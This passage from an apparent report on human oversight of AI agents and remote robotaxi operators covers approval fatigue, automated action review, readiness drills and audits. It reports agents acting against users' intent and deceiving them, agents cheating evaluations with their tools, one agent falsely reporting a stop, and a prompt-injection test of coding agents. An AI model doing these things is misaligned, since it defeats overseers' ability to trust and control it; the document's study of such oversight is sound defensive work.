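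Reading a random sample is better for finding recurring faults than isolated ones. A 5% sample of the original line count would take about 67 hours to read, or six hours a day. If each of the 19 regressions was visible in one place and the reader noticed every one in her sample, she would expect to find about one, with a 38% chance of finding none. But if one file in 20 contained an empty stand-in, reading 60 random files would give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would be enough to correct the instructions.

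Bun was an unusually favorable case because the new program only had to do what the old one did, whereas a market analysis has no existing version to check against. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from people checking the work themselves to relying on evidence the agent can produce, such as test results and screenshots. For office work, this evidence might be a source for every figure and totals that match the ledger. The operator needs to get some of it independently, because agents sometimes misreport their work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception.

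### Ninety-seven approvals out of a hundred

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. But when Claude presents whole plans, users reject 39% of them.

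Careful reviewers can still have a high approval rate. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive operator who cared only about safety would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action before it happens, on the same commands.

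| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so human approval of this kind added almost nothing to the automated check.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But 13.6% is so low that even considerably more careful users would miss most dangerous commands.

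The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. Part of the drop may instead be due to who reaches 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner.

Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how long people spend on each prompt, which would help show whether they read the prompts or just click through them. For illustration, spending 30 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day would take 50 minutes, while spending two seconds on each would take just over three minutes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

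### What experience changes

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 or more did so in over 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners.

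This may show that experienced users trust the agent with routine steps and save their attention for problems. But someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so the higher interruption rate is weak evidence of greater vigilance. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code asked users to approve every step by default. Some of the shift may be people changing a setting they disliked.

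Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, so a senior engineer working in an unfamiliar language could count as a beginner.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 |
| Words the agent writes per instruction | About 600 | About 3,200 |
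| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level, which is encouraging for employers because they can teach basic competence much faster than mastery.

These comparisons are partly circular because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert.

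Experts, who are best able to find a mistake, also hand over the most work with each instruction, and so have more to read. Assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes per instruction to read everything the agent wrote, while a novice would need two and a half.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step, following a long plan and foreseeing side effects. She can't keep up with the volume, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also gets less practice at weighing evidence and doing the work herself. Beginners may never learn the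 work well enough to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues add a step to Bainbridge's 1983 argument. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count approval as success, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Users would then check carefully even less often, making their next approvals less informative still.

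They want developers and employers to share the job of preventing it. Developers could:

- have the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation
- ask at important moments what evidence would change her mind
- group related actions so that she can review a finished piece of work
- have software check whatever does not need human judgment

Employers could schedule breaks and rotations, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also avoid appointing a reviewer who benefits from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring review times and planting known errors too, but they warn that employers could use this data for workplace surveillance.

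Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and its evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. The claim that people stop reading prompts is well supported, including by Anthropic's later test. The claim that using agents causes a lasting loss of skill rests on studies of other tasks, such as the disputed Polish colonoscopy results, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is far from showing that an accountant can no longer spot a false entry. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and do not show it in a particular product.

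They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user must authorize, often while a long plan is still running. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise, though nobody has shown that they catch more errors as a result.

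The remedies can also conflict. A question that makes someone think is useful twice a day, but if it appeared 100 times a day, people would click through it without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a developer that adds such questions could lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Different models fail differently

An operator who has learned one model's faults may be badly prepared for the next. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents read as they worked. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, using the agent versions available in July 2026.

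| Model | Attacks that succeeded with full access | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic paid for this test of its own product against a competitor's, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review, so the gap may have changed. But an operator who switched between models this different without warning would probably check far too little. Automatic review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, so operators also need to know which settings their training assumed.

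Agents can also misbehave when nobody is attacking them. The US standards agency NIST has found that they can use their tools to cheat in evaluations, and it built software to search its old test records for examples. One operator may see too few cases to learn a new model's habits, so the organization should pool what its operators find and share it before others switch to that model. Specific lessons are the most useful, such as the fact that Sumner's agents wrote long comments that revealed their workarounds, though another model might leave a workaround with no comment.

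Frequent updates also make it harder to follow a sensible policy from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* proposes that agents should earn autonomy one type of operation at a time, as the organization records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Suppose a company wants to be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of an agent's refunds are wrong. It needs about 300 correct refunds in a row, which takes six months at 50 a month, and the model may have changed several times by then. The company can save time by keeping those 300 cases and testing each new model on them before it goes live, which fits AWS's advice to retest after every model update. It would still have to watch for errors that the old cases do not cover.

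### Ask only about what matters

In *Four security principles*, a summary of its advice to NIST, Amazon Web Services (AWS) criticizes having people approve everything. It warns that approval becomes a reflex when there are too many decisions, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". Under AWS's guidance in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, an agent can read data without approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The reviewer should see the agent's reasons, its sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the action normally stays blocked.

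The main benefit of reviewing only consequential actions is time. If, for example, 4 of an agent's 200 daily actions are consequential, an operator can spend five minutes on each, or 20 minutes in total. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage when a question is worth answering, although they may reject plans over taste as well as safety.

The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. Many small changes can add up to a harmful result without any of them triggering a review. Bad advice from an agent can also escape review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had acted on wrong advice an agent took from an outdated internal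 wiki. A rule about the agent's actions would not have caught this, because the engineer took the action.

### Let software check first

Automated checks aren't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment auto mode did about equally well however long the session lasted. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

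AWS and Anthropic disagree about how to check an agent's actions. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision on risk, because text that misleads an agent could also mislead a language model that judges the agent's actions. Anthropic relies heavily on such a model, which can compare an action with what the user asked for. At Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule could have blocked that role too, but only if someone had thought to write it. It seems best to use fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable and a model for the rest.

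A good automated check also recreates Bainbridge's problem. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The operator then has to judge an unusual case after hours without making any judgments. She will do better if the software explains what it blocked and why. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

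### Limit the work in progress

Some of the load comes from running several agents at once. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its result takes 5 minutes to review, the fan-out formula gives 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents per operator. If a new model finishes the same work in 5 minutes but review still takes 5, the number falls to 2. A company that upgrades its agents may therefore need to assign fewer of them to each person.

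A limit on how many agents one person runs protects operators from a growing pile of unread work, and managers can easily enforce it. Operators are under real pressure, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found little supervision in more than 80% of long-running agent turns. But there is little direct evidence on where to set the limit, and a fixed number can be needlessly strict. A cap of five would have ruled out the Bun project, in which one engineer ran 64 agents by supervising the process and its tests. Limiting the amount of finished work awaiting review may be better. Agents whose work passes strong independent tests could then continue, while agents writing letters to customers would have to wait until someone had read the letters.

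### Give the review to someone else

A separate reviewer doesn't need the result by a deadline, so she has less reason to approve it without checking carefully. She can also specialize, and an employer can train her on the current model's faults. Separate review suits work where mistakes hurt people who never chose to use the agent. One example is deciding SNAP food benefits in the United States, where states face financial penalties if more than 6% of their decisions are wrong, according to AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

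Reviewers are expensive, and they may know less about the request than the person who made it. Amazon's senior engineers could also become a bottleneck, or start clicking "approve" as reflexively as anyone else. Reviewers therefore need a limited workload and time to do the underlying work themselves.

Suppose a benefits office processes 10,000 claims a month with an agent, and automated checks send 10% of them to a person. At 12 minutes each, these reviews take 200 hours. The office should also review a random sample of all finished claims, because the checks will miss some errors. A sample of 300 takes another 60 hours, so the office needs roughly two full-time reviewers. If they find 18 wrong decisions in the sample, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 9%, too wide a range to show whether the office is above the 6% limit. Four months of similar samples would narrow the range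 to about 5% to 7%, provided nobody changed the model in the meantime.

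## How can an organization test whether it is ready?

A benefits office can estimate its error rate by rereading a sample of finished claims. A robotaxi company can do the same with everyday requests, but its records contain so few serious failures that it can learn little from them about how its operators would handle one. The company has to stage failures and measure how people respond.

### Records that prove little

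Course completion records can show that every agent attended the training, but not that any of them would notice a silent failure. The software may also have changed since the exam.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that checks under the EU's AI Act could come to rely on such records. An auditor might check off that operators have had adequate training and that the system has a stop button, without watching anyone catch an error or press the button. They contrast this with an empirical test, in which operators monitor the system for a set time and researchers record which errors the operators detect and correct.

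Average response time can hide slow cases. Suppose two teams each face 20 staged failures and have 30 seconds to deal with each one (illustrative figures). One team always takes 10 seconds, while the other takes 5 seconds in 18 cases and 55 seconds in two. Both teams average 10 seconds, but the second is too late one time in ten. A failure that nobody responds to has no response time, so it isn't counted in the average.

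### Better measures and their gaps

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze-and-ask test (SAGAT) | Whether the operator knows what is happening | Whether she can and will act on it |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | How demanding the work felt | Short peaks, and errors she never noticed |
| Time to correct intervention | Whether help comes before harm | Failures nobody corrected, unless testers count them as too late |
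| Missed failures | How often a problem gets past her | Needless stops |
| Needless interventions | How often she interferes with a system that is working | Dangers she overlooked |

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the screens and ask questions about all three levels of awareness. They might ask a remote operator which car is blocking a lane, why it stopped and what it will do if she doesn't respond. They then compare her answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

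*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between two displays, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used the method as intended. Both figures may be somewhat too high, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. There is also little evidence that SAGAT gives the same person a consistent score. A company can therefore use it with some confidence to compare two screens or training courses, but shouldn't use it alone to certify an individual.

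An alternative method asks operators questions while they work and lets them wait to answer until they are less busy. It detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is even easier, but Moens and colleagues found that these ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a task has gone well.

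Even an accurate awareness score doesn't prove that an operator will intervene well, because the operator may fully understand a scene but lack the authority to act. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from 1988, asks people to rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. In the full version, they also compare the aspects in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight:

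workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

| Aspect (illustrative scores) | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 1,130 ÷ 15, or about 75. A simple average of the six ratings would be only 58, because it counts physical demand as much as time pressure. Testers should ask for a rating soon after each busy period, since one rating for a whole shift could hide ten minutes of overload. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen add that pilots work in teams, which makes both workload and awareness harder to measure. A crew's average workload can look acceptable when one member is overwhelmed and another has nothing to do.

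Testers should time an intervention from the moment evidence of the failure first appears on the operator's screen until the right action takes effect. A quick wrong answer, like the one in Austin, would not end the measurement.

Missed failures and needless interventions have to be read together, because an operator who stops every car will never miss a failure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling meaningful signs from background noise. The standard measure of this ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

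d′ = z(share of failures caught) − z(share of normal cases stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The three operators in the table are illustrative.

| Operator | Caught, out of 100 failures | Stopped, out of 1,000 normal cases | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Bea | 90 | 500 | 1.3 |
| Cleo | 60 | 4 | 2.9 |

Bea catches as many failures as Ana, but only by stopping half of all cases. Cleo can tell failures from normal cases as well as Ana can, but she waits for much stronger evidence before she acts. Another course on recognizing failures would probably do little for Cleo, so her manager should find out whether she fears blame for a mistaken stop.

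### Is the technology ready for people?

Some test failures come from equipment that few people could use well. The US Army designed the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, to hit its target 60% of the time. In soldiers' hands, the original design would have hit only 30% of the time, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* (2022). Firing it took 18 steps, and the engineers had not considered what soldiers could physically and mentally do. Tests of the missile's technology alone could have missed this problem.

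The Human Readiness Level scale, an American standard (ANSI/HFES 400-2021), should expose such problems earlier. Its nine levels match the Technology Readiness Levels that NASA introduced in the 1970s. The table summarizes the comparison in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024).

| Level | Technology | Readiness for human use |
|---|---|---|
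| 1 | Basic principles known | Relevant human abilities and behavior known |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Human-centered concepts and guidelines defined |
| 3 | Critical functions proved possible | Requirements for supporting people set |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Models and tests of partial tasks complete |
| 5 | Components work in relevant conditions | Prototypes evaluated in realistic simulations of partial tasks |
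| 6 | Prototype works in relevant conditions | Full design demonstrated in a high-fidelity simulator or the real setting |
| 7 | Prototype works in the operational setting | Representative users test it there with the system's hardware and software |
| 8 | Finished system qualified | Representative users test the finished system in real operations, and it wins approval |
| 9 | System proven in use | People use it successfully across its operating conditions, with systematic monitoring |

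*A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* assigns levels 1 to 3 to research, 4 to 6 to demonstrations, and 7 to 9 to full-scale testing and deployment. A wide gap between a system's technology and human readiness levels is a warning. Johnsen and Aminoff assessed an autonomous ferry at technology level 4 to 5 that only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. The low human readiness score partly reflected poor records, because the project had done a lot of work on human factors but had not documented it systematically. The assessment still prompted the team to define what remote operators would need to know and how to measure their performance.

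The scale rates the technology, not whether a given shift has enough trained, rested people. A robotaxi could reach level 8 in tests with well-staffed crews and then go into service with half as many operators.

### Write down who does what

Before staging failures, an organization needs a clear account of how its oversight should work. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this, developed from a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The template first covers the work being overseen: the task, the AI system, its users and their organization. It then covers the oversight, including its purpose, technology, personnel and organization, and how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

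The template covers oversight at three levels. People at the real-time level deal with individual outputs, those at the systemic level look for patterns and change the system, and those at the compliance level enforce rules and contracts. The next table draws on the researchers' air traffic control example, and its last column adds a test based on each entry.

| Field | Entry for air traffic control | A way to test it |
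|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep aircraft apart and traffic moving, with no way to pause a flight | Stage a conflict at the boundary between two controllers' sectors |
| AI system | Predicts paths and recommends ways to avoid collisions, but may solve one conflict by creating another | Offer a recommendation that does this |
| Oversight technology | Collision warnings and displays of each sector's load | Silence one warning |
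| Oversight personnel | Controllers and supervisors, who may disable a faulty system | Time how long they take to disable it |
| Monitor and assess risk | Compare the AI's output with other instruments, and judge the danger | Make two sources disagree |
| Decide | Accept, change or override a recommendation, or ask someone else | Give the controller and supervisor different information |
| Intervene | If the main system is unusable, use a basic backup to land every aircraft | Run a busy hour on the backup |

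At the systemic level, experienced controllers and engineers review errors and trends, often weekly or monthly. Compliance staff can demand evidence and suspend a system or a person.

Filling in the template can itself reveal a problem. In a hiring example, it showed that two official overseers might each leave a decision to the other. But Gaube and colleagues completed their examples themselves, and an entry can be stated confidently and still be wrong. Their air traffic example states that controllers are highly trained in interpreting signals, and an organization should use a drill to check claims like this.

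They also note that changes to air traffic systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. This requirement is sensible, but a run without incidents is fairly weak evidence if the testers only wait for one to happen. A fault that causes an incident once every 30 days on average has about a 50% chance of causing none in three weeks.

### Designing a readiness drill

Staged failures in training teach operators what to look for, but a readiness drill has to measure what operators do without help. The instructor therefore gives no hints, and the organization counts the result even if it is embarrassing.

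A robotaxi company could show simulated cars alongside real ones on operators' normal screens. As with planted test cases, operators' responses to the simulated cars must not reach real cars, and staff must not know when to expect a drill. A drill director must be able to end the drill immediately if a real emergency needs the operator. Drills should be scheduled at random, and the schedule should include the last hour of a night shift, the minutes after a handover, heavy rain and a new software release.

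Some drills should begin when the operator is busy with something else. Saghafian and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over an automated vehicle. A drill that starts with the operator already looking at the right car doesn't measure this delay.

| Drill | What the operators face | What counts as success |
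|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | A car's video freezes late in a quiet watch, with no alarm | Someone notices, and the car gets no advice based on old video |
| Wrong suggestion | The software proposes driving past a stopped school bus | The operator rejects it and holds the car |
| Harmless oddity | A label flickers on a car that is driving correctly | Nobody stops the car |
| Fleet-wide surge | Hundreds of cars request help, while emergency calls rise and one desk loses power | Urgent cases come first, and the supervisor suspends service at the agreed trigger |
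| Stop order | An operator orders a moving car to stop | It stops in a safe place within the set time and stays there until two people approve a restart |

The surge should resemble the San Francisco blackout, with hotline calls and blocked streets as well as a long queue. To keep real passengers safe, a company with several centers can quietly send one center's live requests to the others and replace them with simulated ones.

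Stop orders also need physical tests, because a simulated car may stop when a real one would not. Testers can try the orders on a closed track in every mode, with a weak connection and with two operators giving contradictory commands. They should also check whether people obey stop orders. A supervisor might cancel the stop to keep a passenger on schedule, or a field crew might restart the car without knowing why it stopped.

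In a test with an AI agent that pays invoices, an operator could order the agent to stop halfway through a batch. Testers would then check the bank's records as well as the agent's screen, because the agent may report that it has stopped while a scheduled job or a second agent it started keeps sending payments.

### How many drills are enough?

Suppose operators miss a certain kind of failure 5% of the time. Their chance of getting through 58 independent drills without a miss is 0.95^58, or 5.1%. With 59 drills, it falls to 4.85%. A company therefore needs 59 drills without a miss to conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To conclude that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995.

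Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on the harm a missed failure could cause. If a fleet has 20 such failures a year, that rate means about one miss a year. That may be tolerable when the result is a blocked driveway, but not when a car drives past children getting off a bus.

Requiring a perfect series also fails many good teams. Operators who miss only 1% of failures would have a 55% chance of getting through 59 drills without a miss. A company can allow some misses if it runs more drills and sets both numbers beforehand.

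| Drills | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

All three plans give the same 95% assurance that the true rate is below 5%. The company must not repeat the 59-drill test until the team passes, because a team with a true miss rate of 5% would have about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

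The calculation also assumes that each drill is a separate trial. Ten simulated requests in one surge are not, because the same tired shift and the same confusing screen affect them all. The usual correction is

effective number of drills = number of drills ÷ (1 + (drills per group − 1) × correlation within a group)

Suppose a company runs six surges with ten requests each, and results within a surge have a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure). The 60 requests provide only about as much evidence as 11 independent drills. The company also needs separate series of drills for a frozen camera and a wrong suggestion, because success with one is little evidence of success with the other. Five types of failure would take 295 drills, or most of a year at one a day. By then the software will probably have changed, so a company with frequent releases has to drill faster or repeat the drills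 that a release affects.

### Why a drill should come as a surprise

An operator who knows that a drill starts at ten o'clock will be watching the screen when it begins. The drill then measures how well she understands, decides and acts, but it is a weak test of whether she would notice a problem without warning. Managers may also prepare for an announced drill by adding staff or assigning their best people.

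In the Berlin experiments, 80% of participants who had only been warned about missed alarms missed the first silent fault, and 22% missed the next. If a company staged ten such faults in a day and the miss rate stayed at 22% after the first, its average would be about 28%. That average would badly understate the risk of missing the next real failure, which will probably come after months without one.

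A company should therefore spread its drills out and report the first failure of each shift separately. No company seems to have studied how announced and unannounced drills of remote operators compare, so the size of the effect on trained staff is uncertain. The nearest support comes from Moens and colleagues, who report that random timing helps protect SAGAT results from bias.

If operators have a surprise drill every shift, they will start to expect it, and after enough drills they may treat a real emergency as an exercise. The company can reduce both problems by leaving long, irregular gaps between drills and requiring the same response to every apparent emergency.

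### What an outside audit can add

A company that designs and grades its own drills has reasons to make them easy, so an outsider should check them. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and, after reviewing training and watching daily work, confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice.

This is better evidence than a company's word that its training is good. But Waymo's published summary gives no error rates, response times or results of staged failures, so a reader can't tell how often agents give wrong answers or how they would cope with a surge. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came two months later. The auditors may still have been right, because a company can follow a best practice and make some errors, so the public needs to know the error rate as well.

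A stronger audit would let the auditor choose the failures and the dates. The company would then publish the number of drills, the misses, the late interventions and the needless ones, along with the staffing and the software version. It could withhold the exact scenarios so that operators can't rehearse them.

Langer and colleagues fairly object that empirical tests need expert staff and that results from one setting may not apply to another. The drills themselves may take little of operators' time, since 59 of them at 15 minutes each add up to less than 15 hours. Most of the work is in designing realistic failures and interpreting the results. Small firms could share scenarios and use a checklist first, as Langer and colleagues suggest, then run empirical tests where the checklist's results are unclear. For a system that can kill someone, though, a checklist alone seems inadequate even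 if its results are clear.

### Results that should stop a launch

The organization should set its limits before it sees any results, because managers facing a launch date will find reasons to excuse a bad score. The responses in this table are proposals, and the numerical limits would depend on how much harm each failure could do.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A car or agent fails to obey a valid stop order, even once | Halt deployment until engineers have found the cause and tested the repair in every mode |
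| Operators miss a dangerous failure more often than the limit allows | Delay, or exclude the conditions in which it occurs |
| Correct interventions often come too late | Lower the speed, give earlier alerts or make the response automatic |
| A surge overwhelms the desk | Keep the fleet at a size the desk has handled in a drill |
| Operators stop many working cars but miss few failures | Proceed only if the stops do little harm, and improve the alarms |
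| Operators intervene well but report very high workload | Add no more vehicles until the cause is clear |

A single failure by a car to carry out a stop order deserves a harsher response than a single failure that an operator misses. People make occasional errors even in a good system, but a software fault that blocks a stop order may block it on every car at once. Operator drills are also too few to prove that stopping is reliable, so engineers should run thousands of automated stop tests on each release.

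The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a driverless car needs much stricter remote assistance safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel. A company whose remote operators fail a drill could therefore delay its driverless launch but keep testing with safety drivers in the cars while it fixes the problem, provided its tests have shown that those drivers pay attention.

After the repair, the operators need new scenarios, because a perfect score on the old ones may only show that they remember the answers.
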